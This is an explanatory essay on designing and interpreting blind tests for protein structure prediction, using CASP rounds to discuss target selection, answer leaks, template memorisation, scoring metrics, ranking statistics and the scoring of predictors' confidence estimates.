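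A test that leaves out easy cases doesn't show how common hard cases are or how well the program does on easy ones, so the biologist can't calculate the program's overall success rate of 82 percent from its 30 percent on hard cases. If the program succeeds on 95 percent of easy cases, it will succeed on about 92 percent of her proteins when 5 percent of them are hard, but on only 62.5 percent when half are.

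The rule is also biased against AlphaFold3. Suppose AlphaFold3 and a rival each get 80 out of 100 proteins right, and their failures are independent. The rival will then get about 16 of the 20 proteins AlphaFold3 gets wrong right. If the organisers use only those 20, AlphaFold3 scores zero and the rival scores about 80 percent, although the two are equally good.

In practice the gap would be smaller, because laboratories don't apply the rule strictly and most entrants build on some version of AlphaFold and share many of its failures. The rule favors groups that use a different approach. One of these, kozakovvajda, did best on antibodies in CASP16, before the rule existed, by starting from an older technique that fits two proteins together physically. A similar success in CASP17 would be harder to interpret, because beating AlphaFold3 on proteins chosen for its failures is much easier than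 beating it on a fair sample. The rule also makes ColabFold less useful for comparing rounds, since ColabFold runs an earlier AlphaFold and will probably do poorly on many of the same proteins.

The way laboratories apply the rule may also exclude proteins that AlphaFold3 predicts wrongly but with high confidence. A laboratory with a finished structure can check AlphaFold3's model against it, but one still working on the structure may have to rely on the program's own estimate of its confidence. It would then offer the proteins with low confidence estimates and hold back those with high ones, even where the model is wrong. Users most need to know about these errors, because nothing warns them. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking for proteins before anyone has run a program on them, and screening them later, once the true structures are known.

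### Choosing a sample

Anyone who designs a blind test has to decide which questions its result should apply to, and so does anyone who picks which of an oracle's answers to audit.

A random sample suits a designer who wants to know how often the answers are right in general. The closest example in structure prediction is CAMEO, an automated weekly challenge. *Beyond Single Chains* describes how CAMEO starts with every new entry in the PDB, using sequences the archive releases before the structures, and removes duplicates and unsuitable molecules by fixed rules. No laboratory has to volunteer targets. But CAMEO still selects for interesting targets, and its pool contains only molecules that somebody has solved, so its results generalize at most to new PDB entries, not to all proteins.

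The drawback of random sampling is that most of the questions will be easy. Suppose a competitor matches the program above on easy proteins but gets 50 percent of the hard ones right instead of 30 percent. In a random sample of 100 proteins, about 20 will be hard, so the two programs will differ by about four correct answers, a difference that luck can easily produce or hide. With 100 hard proteins, they would differ by about 20. Hard cases are therefore better for ranking strong methods or finding out what they can't do yet.

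A designer can also choose cases that matter to a particular user, as CASP did with the sets from drug companies. These sets came from the kind of work that company chemists often spend years on, varying a molecule that attaches to a well-known protein. AI methods did much better on them than traditional ones, though they often fell short of experimental accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the sets relatively easy, because the PDB already contained structures of the same proteins with other molecules attached. The result is therefore good evidence for a chemist improving a known type of drug, but weak evidence for one starting on a protein that nobody has studied.

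A designer can often get both an overall estimate and a good look at the hard cases by sorting the available questions into easy and hard, drawing at random within each group, and weighting the results by how common each group is in practice. With 50 easy and 50 hard proteins, the program from the example would get about 62 or 63 right. Weighting its 95 percent on easy proteins by 0.8 and its 30 percent on hard ones by 0.2 gives 82 percent again, and the test has examined 50 hard cases instead of 20.

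This works only if the designer knows roughly how common hard questions are and rates the questions' difficulty before seeing any entrant's answers. A program can do the rating, but it should not be one of the competitors. CASP could move towards this with little effort by accepting a few ordinary proteins at random each round and scoring them separately. The organisers could also publish how AlphaFold3 did on the proteins they turned down, so that readers could see how much easier those were.

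## How to keep the answers from the predictors

Once CASP's organisers release a target, its structure has to stay secret until the deadline, usually two weeks later for expert groups. The organisers have little control over what happens in that time. The laboratory that supplied the target has the structure, the PDB may have a copy, and a competing laboratory may be about to publish its own structure of the same protein.

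### How answers get out

The archive can release a structure too early. CASP ROLL, an offshoot of CASP that issued targets between the regular rounds, cancelled its target R0004 for this reason. In *Fourth CASP ROLL target R0004 has been cancelled*, beta_helix passed on the organisers' email to players of Foldit, an online protein-folding game. The PDB had released the structure a week ahead of schedule. The players' predictions were due about a week after that release, so the deadline was apparently close to the planned release date, with no margin for an early release.

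A competitor can also publish first, which a donor's promises to the organisers cannot prevent. This happened with a CASP17 target that the organisers cancelled after one day. CASP lists it as M1370, a complex of RNA and protein from a common-cold virus, with a final deadline two weeks after its release.

Many scientists now post their papers online as preprints, before peer review. Kryshtafovych reported at the 2024 conference that preprints had forced the organisers to cancel two CASP16 targets. A preprint can spoil a target even if it doesn't include the positions of the atoms, because a group with five candidate models may need only a picture of the protein to see which one is right.

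The organisers can also leak information. Kryshtafovych lists one CASP16 complex whose stoichiometry was accidentally revealed during the first stage, when it was supposed to be secret. The organisers publish the target descriptions, so the mistake was probably theirs. They cancelled only the first stage for that complex, since the later stages did not depend on keeping the stoichiometry secret.

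### How many targets leaks have cost

The table shows why organisers cancelled targets in six rounds. It counts each protein or complex that a laboratory donated once, even if the organisers split it into several questions.

| Round | Targets released | Answer leaked | No structure in time | Poor structure | Wrong sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 104 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 75 | 8, including missing structures | counted at left | 0 | 0 |
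| 2020 | 65 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 98 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 103 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026, RNA and DNA list only | 66 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Moult and colleagues report that laboratories supplied 102 of the 104 structures for 2006. For 2018, *Target highlights in CASP13* (Lepore, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2019) counts leaks and missing structures together. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) reports that all eight cancellations in 2020 happened because laboratories had not solved the structures in time, and *Protein target highlights in CASP15* gives the same reason for all five in 2022.

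The 2024 row comes from Kryshtafovych's slides. Its three leaks are the two preprints and the disclosed stoichiometry. Two of the seven cancellations, one for the stoichiometry and one for the wrong sequence, applied only to the first stage. Subtracting the other five from 103 leaves 98 targets, but the total in the organisers' overview is 101, so the two sources probably differ in how some targets are counted.

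From 2020 to 2024, CASP lost three of its 266 targets to known leaks and 16 to missing structures. An organiser who wants to lose as few questions as possible should therefore worry more about late laboratories than about leaks. An unnoticed leak is still more serious than a late laboratory, because it makes the result wrong instead of only making the test smaller.

The two risks also trade off, because only finished structures can leak. In 2006, most structures were finished in advance and few were missing, but four leaked early. In 2020, no target was lost to a known leak, but eight structures were not ready.

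Wrong sequences waste the most work. The organisers cancelled one RNA target in CASP17 on 30 August, 15 days after the final deadline, because its sequence was wrong. Sometimes they can correct a question and ask it again, which they can't do if the answer has leaked. In CASP16 they re-released five drug-like molecules because the original chemical descriptions were wrong, and two targets that were filaments (long assemblies of repeated copies) because almost none of the predictors had noticed that they were filaments.

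### What the countermeasures cost

The PDB can hold a structure back until the predictions are in. It did this on a large scale for the 2006 round, when the biggest donors agreed to a formal hold. Moult and colleagues say that hold lasted three weeks, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues say four. Today it lasts eight weeks. Other researchers have to wait longer for a structure they may need, and the donor risks losing its priority. The hold only keeps the answer from getting out through the donor's own PDB entry, so it could not have prevented the release of the rival structure of M1370 or the two preprints.

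The organisers can also monitor new releases automatically. In 2006 their tracking system recommended cancelling all four of the targets that were dropped because of early release. Such a system takes few resources to run and can catch a structure that the PDB releases by mistake. It can't detect a conference talk, and it will also miss preprints if it monitors only the PDB.

A shorter prediction window leaves less time for a leak. Suppose each structure has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking each day. A target open for three weeks then has about a 10 percent chance of leaking before the deadline, and a target open for two days has about a 1 percent chance. With 100 targets, an organiser would expect about ten leaks in the first case and one in the second.

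CASP shortened its deadlines in 2006, after losing 11 targets to leaks in 2004. Expert groups usually got three weeks per target, and the number of leaked targets fell to four. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit the new limits. But in the same round, nearly all targets came from structural genomics centres under the formal hold, and Moult and colleagues credit that arrangement. Both changes probably helped, but one round isn't enough to tell which helped more.

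Short windows put slow methods at a disadvantage. A program that needs a month of computing time can't compete on a three-week target, even if it would give the best answer. The organisers of the 2006 round therefore extended some deadlines, mainly for the hardest targets, to as much as six weeks. They asked predictors to submit a model by a "soft" deadline at three weeks and let them replace it before the final deadline. If the answer leaked in between, the assessors could ignore the replacements and judge the models submitted in the first three weeks. The organisers had to use this rule once, for target T0295. The rule is worth copying because it requires one extra submission from predictors and can save a target that would otherwise be lost.

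Cancelling a target discards the work of everyone who has already started on it, and may also bias the test. Laboratories are more likely to race for the same structure if it is important, so cancellations may remove some of the questions users care about most. As with other exclusions, organisers should write the cancellation rule beforehand and base it only on when the answer got out.

### Leaks that nobody notices

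The table includes only leaks that somebody noticed. A crystallographer may describe a structure to a friend who builds prediction programs. A predictor may review the laboratory's paper for a journal or remember a poster from a conference the year before. None of these leaks would show up in a search of the archive.

It doesn't take many such leaks to distort a score. Suppose a program would get 40 percent of the targets right without help. Its developers have seen the answers to a tenth of the targets and get all of those right. Their measured success rate is

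0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 36% + 10% = 46%.

Predictors who had seen some of the answers and scored 46 percent would finish ahead of an honest rival with a true success rate of 44 percent. Few people would question a score of 46 percent, although a sudden leap in accuracy attracts suspicion, as AlphaFold 2's did in 2020.

The error equals the leaked share multiplied by the program's failure rate, here 0.1 × 60 percent, or six percentage points. Weak programs therefore gain the most. With the same leaks, a program that is right 90 percent of the time would score 91 percent, while one that is right 10 percent of the time would score 19 percent, almost twice its true rate.

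An organiser who can set an upper limit on the share of targets that leaked can also calculate a minimum for a program's true success rate. If at most a tenth of the targets leaked, a program that scored 46 percent must have got at least 40 percent of the others right, even if it got every leaked one right. The upper limit is hard to justify, because the organiser has to estimate how many leaks nobody found.

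### Answers that are partly public

Even when a laboratory keeps a structure secret, the answer can be partly known if the PDB already holds a good template. CASP has always allowed predictors to copy from templates, because biologists do the same. But a test full of such targets shows little about how a program would do on proteins without a good template.

The CASP15 target MfnG shows how this works within a single protein. *Protein target highlights in CASP15* describes MfnG as a bacterial enzyme that attaches a small chemical group to the amino acid tyrosine. Predictors had to place two molecules on it: the tyrosine, and SAH, which is what the helper molecule becomes after supplying the group. The accuracy measure was root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a kind of average distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms. RMSD is given in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth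 of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

Many related enzymes hold SAH similarly, so a predictor could place it to within about 1.8 Å by lining up the target with known relatives, even though the closest relative shared only 25 percent of the target's sequence. The best predictions were within 0.37 Å for one copy of SAH and 0.53 Å for the other. The tyrosine site varies more between relatives, and predictions there were generally less accurate, though several were within 1.2 Å. Both tasks came from the same secret structure, but public information helped much more with SAH than with tyrosine.

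A related protein in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) doesn't help predictors who fail to recognise it. Lepore and colleagues include a human protein from the 2018 round that is similar in shape to a rat protein in the PDB. The rat structure matched the target slightly better than the best submitted model, scoring 58.7 against 56.1 on a measure of structural overlap. But a sensitive sequence search linked only 22 percent of the target's chain to the rat protein. Templates are easier to find once the true structure is known, so a later search can exaggerate how much help the predictors had.

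Programs such as AlphaFold make it harder to judge how much a prediction relies on known structures, because they train on most of the Protein Data Bank. Developers can name a template they copied from, but they usually can't say which of tens of thousands of training structures produced a given answer. Developers of general AI systems have the same problem when test questions turn up in their training data.

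### The drug companies' molecules

CASP16 kept the answers to its test of drug-like molecules secret. Predictors had to work out each molecule's pose, its exact position and shape on the protein. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the drug companies' sets contained 189 structures of autotaxin, 20 of a viral enzyme called the main protease, 17 of chymase and two of cathepsin G.

The organisers ran AlphaFold3 on the same targets as a baseline. Its median error was just over 1 Å, but a number of bad failures raised the average to nearly 2 Å. At least one group had an accurate pose for almost every target, so the targets AlphaFold3 failed on were not impossible. Specialists usually count a pose as correct if the error is below 2.5 Å, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy a chemist deciding which compound to make next. They suggest a limit of 1 Å, which roughly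 half of AlphaFold3's poses meet.

*Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaFold3 with the entrants by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well each pose reproduced the contacts between molecule and protein. AlphaFold3 averaged 0.8, and the best groups averaged 0.69. Among the entrants, methods that copied from templates did particularly well.

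The success of copying suggests that the archive already contained much of the answer. Besides structures of the same proteins, it held fragments of many of the new compounds, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think these fragments probably helped. Only one target in the round involved a search for a new class of compound. It came from CACHE, a separate challenge, and one group placed the molecule accurately, but a single target is too few to show how well predictors would do on others like it.

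### A benchmark sorted by similarity

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) measures how much familiar examples help prediction programs. Its benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes of proteins with small molecules, all of which the PDB released after 30 September 2021, when the training data for AlphaFold3 and three similar programs ended. The answers were public when the researchers ran the programs, so this was a retrospective test split by date.

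Each complex was compared with the most similar one in the training data. The similarity score is the share of the protein's binding pocket that the two complexes have in common, multiplied by the overlap between the two molecules in the pocket. If 90 percent of the pocket matches but the molecules overlap by only 50 percent, the similarity is 0.9 × 50, or 45 out of 100. A program succeeded if its pose was within 2 Å of the true one and it scored above 0.8 for reproducing the contacts.

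All four programs became less accurate as similarity fell. Two secondary accounts, IPT's *Co-Folding Models* and Apheris' *Co-Folding AI*, describe the decline as almost linear and put the success rate at about 20 percent for the least familiar poses. Apheris helps drug companies train such programs on private data, so it has a commercial reason to stress the limits of public data. But Škrinjar and colleagues found the decline themselves, and they conclude that the programs "largely memorize ligand poses from their training data".

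The 20 percent figure is also imprecise, because few complexes are that unfamiliar. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, which distributes a version of the benchmark with 2,073 complexes, lists 76 with a similarity below 20 and 477 with a similarity of 80 or more. With 76 complexes, chance alone could move a 20 percent success rate by about nine points in either direction.

An average can hide this problem. If a program gets 20 percent of the 76 unfamiliar complexes right and 80 percent of the 477 familiar ones, its overall success rate is 72 percent. Someone who saw only that number would greatly overestimate how well the program would do on a new kind of molecule, even though every complex in the test was newer than the training data.

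The decline would not prove memorisation if unfamiliar complexes were harder to predict, but several checks by Škrinjar and colleagues weaken that explanation. The decline remained when they kept one example from each group of similar complexes, and it appeared in both small and large binding pockets. They also compared two versions of one program. The newer one, Boltz-2, had trained on more than 25,000 additional PDB entries, so more of the test complexes resembled something in its training data. But it did not seem to do better on the complexes that were still unfamiliar.

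The programs usually found the right pocket but placed the molecule in it incorrectly. Even among complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40, the protein on average shared more than 60 percent of its sequence with its closest match in the training data. The programs were better at placing molecules that occur in many different proteins, such as common helper molecules, probably because the training data included them in so many settings.

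Three of the researchers also assessed the CASP16 molecules with Gilson, so the two studies are not fully independent. But *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, which introduces a separate benchmark called PoseBench, also found that programs of this kind have trouble with new poses. These programs still generally did better than conventional methods, so a chemist with an unfamiliar molecule has no obviously better alternative.

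How much this matters depends on what the chemist is working on. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters reports that optimists in drug discovery say most projects involve well-studied proteins, where the programs do well, while others say most effort goes into new targets, where the programs do badly. Walters suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

### Measuring what secrecy can't remove

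A designer can measure this kind of leakage and report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar targets, but can't remove it by guarding the answers better. The measure of familiarity has to fit the question predictors are asked. Developers often treat a protein as new if it shares less than 40 percent of its sequence with anything in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues found many proteins that passed this filter, as MfnG would have, but still had the same shape, pocket and way of holding a molecule as a known relative.

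Another useful check is to compare each prediction with what simple copying would have achieved. In its early rounds, CASP checked whether each model was closer to the true protein structure than the best single template was. According to Moult and colleagues, no model beat its template by more than about 10 percent in 2002, but four did in 2004 and seven in 2006. Those gains came from something the predictors added to the template, so they are better evidence of skill than the models' raw scores.

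Both checks require the designer to know what data a program was trained on. That is possible while developers train on the public archive and state the date at which their data ended, but it may become harder. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the OpenFold3 project is working with drug companies to train on their structures, which will stay private. If a company then donates a target from the same research, the organisers could keep its structure secret from everyone in the contest and still be unable to check whether a program had trained on a very similar one.

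## How to score the answers and how much a score shows

Once a laboratory has sent in its structure, CASP measures how far each model is from it. For single proteins, it usually uses GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), which runs from 0 to 100.

### GDT_TS

A program lays the predicted backbone over the experimental one and counts the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their true positions. It repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 Å, shifting the model each time to bring as many amino acids as possible within the limit. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. If 60 percent of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2 Å, 90 percent within 4 Å and 98 percent within 8 Å, the score is

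(60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

An amino acid that is 90 Å out of place lowers a model's GDT_TS no more than one that is 9 Å out, so GDT_TS is less sensitive to large errors than RMSD is. Suppose a program places 95 of 100 amino acids perfectly but the last five 30 Å from where they belong. With the predicted and actual structures lined up on the correct part, the RMSD is 6.7 Å, which looks like a failure, but the GDT_TS is 95.

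A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves each distance. If 30 percent of the amino acids in the first example are within 0.5 Å, the model gets (30 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 65. The single-protein scores compared earlier for 2022 and 2024 are GDT_HA scores.

Both versions tend to give lower scores to models of large proteins. Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and a program gets each half exactly right but the angle between them badly wrong. Only one half can lie over the true structure at a time, so the model scores about 50. Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted 21 evaluation units in CASP16 for which even the best model scored below 90, and only three of them came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

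Another measure, lDDT, avoids this problem by comparing the distances between neighbouring atoms in the model with the same distances in the experimental structure. It doesn't require superimposing the two structures, so the hinged model would score close to the maximum. lDDT is the better measure for a biologist interested in one small site on the protein, and GDT_TS for one interested in the overall shape.

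### Why one number is not enough

The absurd RNA model mentioned earlier, with its half a million collisions between atoms, was an entry for the CASP16 target R1252. Kryshtafovych showed the start of three of its chains, and their coordinates are identical because the program had put copies of the same molecule on top of one another. The model still scored better for the fit of its chains than the model at the top of the list, which had only 1,582 collisions. Its score was more than twice as high. On a measure of overall shape, the absurd model scored lower, with 0.134 against 0.218.

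A person would notice this at a glance, but there are too many models for people to look at them all. *Comparative Modelling Techniques*, by an assessor from an early round, reports that 265 groups submitted 28,728 models. Computers first compared the models with the experimental structures, and the assessors then looked only at those that seemed particularly interesting.

For proteins, a measure called MolProbity checks for collisions between atoms and for unlikely bond lengths and angles. It doesn't use the experimental structure, so a model with the wrong shape can still get an excellent score. It is only useful together with measures of accuracy.

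Yuan and colleagues combined nine measures to rank the groups on single proteins in CASP16. Three count for a sixth of the total each: GDT_HA, the accuracy of the group's own confidence estimates, and how much the model would help a crystallographer solve the structure. Two others count for an eighth each, and the last four, which include lDDT and MolProbity, count for a sixteenth each.

These weights are partly subjective, so the assessors tested how much they affected the ranking. Removing any one measure left the top groups largely the same, because most of the measures are correlated. Giving MolProbity more weight changed the ranking, since the leading groups often did relatively badly on it. The assessors kept its weight low to stop it from dominating, but someone who needs realistic contacts between atoms could reasonably disagree.

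### From scores to a ranking

Assessors can't simply add up raw scores, because a score of 70 may be poor on one target and outstanding on another. They convert each score into a z-score, which shows how far a model is above or below the average for that target:

z = (model's score − average score) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. If the average is 80 and the standard deviation is 5, a model that scores 90 has a z-score of 2. On a harder target with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 70 gives the same z-score. Because a few very poor models can distort the average, the assessors leave out models with z-scores below −2 and recalculate the z-scores. They then add up each group's z-scores over all targets.

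How assessors treat bad results can decide who wins. Suppose group A gets a z-score of 0.5 on each of ten targets, while group B's risky method gets 2 on four targets and −2 on the other six. If the assessors count negative scores as zero, as CASP often has, B wins by 8 to 5. If they count negative scores but set a floor of −2, A wins by 5 to −4. Counting them as zero encourages groups to try bold methods, while the lower floor helps users find a dependable one. Yuan and colleagues tried both and chose −2, partly because it separated the groups better. They argue that consistency matters now that most targets are easy. In the same round, Fadini, Studer and Read used zero to rank groups on their confidence estimates (*Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, 2025).

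Missing entries raise the same issue. Yuan and colleagues gave a group −2 for each target it skipped, so skipping was never better than a bad answer. If a skipped target scores zero, a group loses nothing by skipping one on which it expects to be below average. Averaging only over the targets a group attempted would be even worse, because a group could then enter only where it expected to win. Read, Studer and Fadini ranked groups by sums instead of such averages when judging estimates for complexes, according to their conference slides, *EMA assessment for CASP16*.

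Z-scores also hide the size of a lead. On a target where nearly everyone scores about 95, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a one-point lead adds as much to a z-score as a 30-point lead on the hard target above. A ranking should therefore come with the raw scores.

Assessors must also decide which of a group's five models to count. The main CASP16 ranking for single proteins used the best of the five, which nobody can identify before the experimental structure is known. A user who wants one answer gets the group's first choice. When Yuan and colleagues ranked the groups by first choices, the AlphaFold3 server rose to second place, and the winner's lead over it was no longer statistically significant. Many leading groups ranked their best model first only slightly more often than the 20 percent expected from guessing.

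To check whether a lead could be luck, Yuan and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, using the targets that both had attempted. They drew a random sample of these targets, allowing repeats, and added up each group's scores. They did this 1,000 times and counted how often each group won. If a group wins 970 times, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few lucky targets. In the main stage of CASP16, five entries from two laboratories were significantly ahead of the rest.

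### How much assessors may decide afterwards

Assessors can add measures after the entries are in, and this has often been useful. Moult and colleagues describe how one assessor in 2006 tested whether models were good enough to help solve crystal structures. A similar measure now makes up a sixth of the formula for single proteins. Another assessor compared the hydrogen bonds in each model with those in the best template and found that many models were better than people had thought.

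An assessor with dozens of measures to choose from can probably make a plausible case for any of several winners. Hiding the groups' names prevents deliberate favouritism, but the assessor can still settle on whichever formula gives the clearest or most interesting result.

CASP limits this freedom by also applying the previous round's criteria. Fadini and colleagues tested programs that estimate how accurate a model is where two chains touch. In 2022, the correlation between the estimates and the real lDDT averaged 0.50 for the top three groups. For 2024, the assessors changed lDDT to also penalise contacts that appear only in the model, and the correlation was 0.72. With the old definition it was 0.67, so 0.05 of the apparent gain of 0.22 came from the new definition and at most 0.17 from better programs.

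Designers can further limit assessors' discretion by publishing the main formula before the season starts. Assessors could still add other measures, as long as they reported them separately and did not change the main ranking.

### Baselines and the best of everybody

A score of 82 means little unless the reader knows what a freely available program would have scored. CASP therefore lists ColabFold and the AlphaFold3 server among the entrants on its results page, *3D structure evaluation*. AlphaFold3 came out on 8 May 2024, just as the season was starting. Arne Elofsson, who also competed with his own group, supplied its predictions. It would be better for someone outside the contest to run the baseline, though an automatic server leaves little room for favouritism.

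*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* concludes that the program did about as well as the top predictors on proteins and complexes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that ColabFold and AlphaFold3 had the same median GDT_TS on single proteins, but ColabFold had a lower average, largely because it fell more than 10 points behind on seven targets. The best individual entry, Yang-Server, beat AlphaFold3 mainly because it had fewer bad failures. For an ordinary protein, a biologist would gain little by using the winner instead of the free baseline.

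CASP also reports the best score any group achieved on each target, which overstates how well one user can do. Suppose ten programs are each right half the time, and their failures are independent. At least one will be right on 99.9 percent of targets, but a user who can't tell which one to trust will be right on only 50 percent. In CASP16, any one group came within half a point of the best model on only about a fifth of the evaluation units.

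The finding that CASP16's predictors got the overall fold of every protein right depends on judging each protein by the best model from any group. For one target, a fragment of a protein from a bird virus, most models showed a long helix where the experiment showed the chain folding back to form part of a sheet. According to Yuan and colleagues, four of the five models from the Wallner group, which generates very large numbers of candidates, resembled the true structure, as did a few models from other groups. The target therefore counts as a success for the field, although a biologist who had run one ordinary program would probably have got the wrong shape.

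The best-of-everybody score is still worth publishing, because it shows how much users would gain from a reliable way of choosing between programs.

### Errors in the experimental structures

If an experimental structure contains errors, a perfect prediction will not score 100. For example, if the laboratory has misplaced 4 percent of the amino acids by more than 8 Å, a completely correct prediction will score about 96, while one with the same errors as the laboratory's structure will score 100.

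Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that most single-protein models have reached this limit because scores have levelled off. The median of the best GDT_TS scores has been above 90 since AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020, and it has hardly risen in that time. But this is weak evidence on its own, because scores would also level off if the field had stopped improving, which is plausible when most groups build on the same program.

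Doing the experiment twice can measure the limit directly. CASP16 tested predictions of where water and ions gather around an RNA enzyme for which two independent cryo-EM studies were available. The agreement between the studies gave an estimate of the best score a prediction could achieve. The predictions scored considerably lower, so the difference between the two experiments could not explain the whole gap between prediction and experiment. Kryshtafovych and colleagues warn that other factors, such as radiation damage to the sample, may still have contributed.

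The limit probably depends on the experimental method. In recent rounds, predictions have almost always agreed less well with NMR structures than with other structures, for reasons that Kryshtafovych and colleagues say are not fully understood. On CASP's results page, the top 20 entries average 41 out of 100 on the NMR protein with the disputed helix and 99 on the easiest protein. An organiser who mixed NMR and other structures without saying so could mistake a change in laboratory methods for a change in the programs.

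When a prediction and an experimental structure disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions matched less well where the experimental structure had a poor MolProbity score, which suggests errors in the experiment. They also found that experimental structures contain more unusual backbone angles than the best models do. They take this as a sign that programs smooth out real irregularities, such as slightly bent helices. Each explanation is probably right for some proteins.

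Resolving such a disagreement requires the raw data. For the three CASP16 targets where an assessor suggested improvements, he compared how well the experimental and predicted structures each fitted the cryo-EM map of the molecule, which doesn't depend on any prediction. If organisers instead corrected an answer whenever most predictors disagreed with it, the predictors would influence the answers they are scored against, and the test would no longer be independent of them.

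Some proteins have more than one correct shape. When the known shapes of a target differed by more than 1 Å, Yuan and colleagues compared each model with all of them and scored it on the best match. This is fairer to predictors who chose a shape other than the one the laboratory listed first, but it also makes a high score slightly easier to get. The rule should therefore apply to every entrant, and the report should name the affected targets.

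### What eight targets can show

Zhang and colleagues assessed eight immune complexes in CASP16, each an antibody or a similar molecule attached to another protein. The group that did best on them, kozakovvajda, got acceptable results on five (62.5 percent) and scored poorly on the other three.

That percentage is very uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true success rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. For a share p of successes among n targets, one good method, the Wilson interval, is

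(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 (an ordinary constant here, not a z-score from the rankings). With p = 0.625 and n = 8, the interval runs from about 31 to 86 percent. The method might fail on most immune complexes or succeed on nearly all of them. With 50 successes on 80 targets, the interval would be 52 to 72 percent. The same formula gives error bounds for an audit of an oracle's answers.

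Comparing rounds is just as hard. CASP15 also had eight immune complexes. A method with a constant success rate of 60 percent would get three to seven of eight right in about 93 of 100 rounds. Its score could therefore double from three to six between rounds even if the method had not improved.

Submitting more models does not solve this problem. *IgPose* describes a later program that its developers tested on 4,352 models submitted for these eight complexes. Testing on thousands of models can show how well a program distinguishes good models from bad ones for those eight, but it reveals little about how the program would perform on other complexes. The interval also assumes that the eight are a random sample of the complexes a user cares about, which they are not.

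Examining individual successes can still be useful. *Modeling Protein–Protein and Protein–Ligand Interactions by the ClusPro Team in CASP16* reports scores of 0.827, 0.933 and 0.930, out of 1, on three of the complexes. In each case the team's best model was also its first choice, so a user would have received it. But the team selected these examples itself, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

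### Choosing the best of 200

The interval of 31 to 86 percent is also too favourable, because kozakovvajda attracted attention by doing best. Suppose each of the 200 methods in CASP16 had a true success rate of 50 percent on eight targets, and their successes were independent. The chance that a particular method gets all eight right is 1 in 256. The chance that at least one of the 200 does is

1 − (255/256)^200 = 54%.

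At least one method will almost certainly get seven or more right. Someone who looked only at the winner would see a success rate of at least 88 percent for a method that is right half the time.

More targets reduce the problem but don't remove it. On 100 targets, the best of these 200 equal methods would typically get about 64 right. The effect in CASP is smaller, since many entrants share AlphaFold's successes and failures and no category attracts all 200 methods. Still, an organiser should treat a first win mainly as a reason to test the method again on new targets. According to Yuan and colleagues, two of the top groups on single proteins in 2022 were less competitive in 2024. They may have been lucky in 2022, or their rivals may have since adopted AlphaFold3.

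Organisers can also demand stronger evidence when there are many entrants. A common standard accepts a result if luck would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. With 200 methods that are no better than the baseline, about ten would pass. A simple correction divides the 5 percent by the number of methods, which gives 0.025 percent. If the baseline is right half the time, even a perfect score on eight targets fails this stricter standard, because luck would produce it about 0.4 percent of the time. A perfect score would pass only with 12 or more targets.

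Large effects can be distinguished from luck. PEZYFoldings ranked its best model first on 30 of 74 evaluation units. A group that guessed would do this well less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the result is very unlikely to be luck, even for the best of 200 groups.

### Scoring predictors' confidence

Users need to know which parts of a prediction to trust, so predictors also submit an estimate of accuracy for each part of a model. Since 2022, CASP has asked for these estimates as predicted lDDT scores (pLDDT), from 0 to 100. Once the experimental structure is available, the assessors calculate the actual lDDT and compare it with the predicted scores.

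Fadini and colleagues scored the size of the differences between the estimated and real values, which was more useful than a correlation would have been. Suppose a program gives three amino acids estimates of 95, 90 and 85, and the real values are 75, 70 and 65. The correlation is perfect, but every estimate is 20 points too high, and a user who trusts anything above 80 would wrongly trust all three.

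The assessors judged all five models for each target, because a program should assign low confidence to its bad models as well as high confidence to its good ones. A group could therefore get an excellent confidence score by submitting very bad models and correctly rating them as bad, so confidence scores are only useful alongside accuracy scores.

Fadini and colleagues evaluated 54 predictors on 93 evaluation units. All the best results came from the 25 predictors who mostly gave a separate confidence estimate for each atom instead of one for each amino acid, and the top predictors had all used AlphaFold3. Yuan and colleagues used a different formula and also ranked the AlphaFold3 server first for its confidence estimates.

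With good estimates, crystallographers can give less weight to the doubtful parts of a model when they use it to solve a structure. For the AlphaFold3 server's models, a measure of usefulness for this purpose averaged 13.0 without weighting. It rose to 16.3 with one estimate per amino acid and to 17.6 with one per atom.

One group, PLMfold, appeared to have improved on AlphaFold3's estimates. At the conference, Read and colleagues noted that it "could be doing something interesting". They later spoke to the group but found nothing in its method that would explain an improvement, and the lead disappeared when they removed the three most favourable of the 93 targets. The evidence for an improvement therefore came from very few targets. This doesn't prove that the lead was luck, because removing a group's best results will shrink any lead.

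Few groups seem to have changed the confidence estimates they got from AlphaFold, so the ranking mostly separated groups that used AlphaFold3 from those that used an older version. Fadini and colleagues recommend that future rounds rank only groups that do more than pass on another program's confidence estimates.

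## How to tell a real success from a leak, and what blind tests did to published claims

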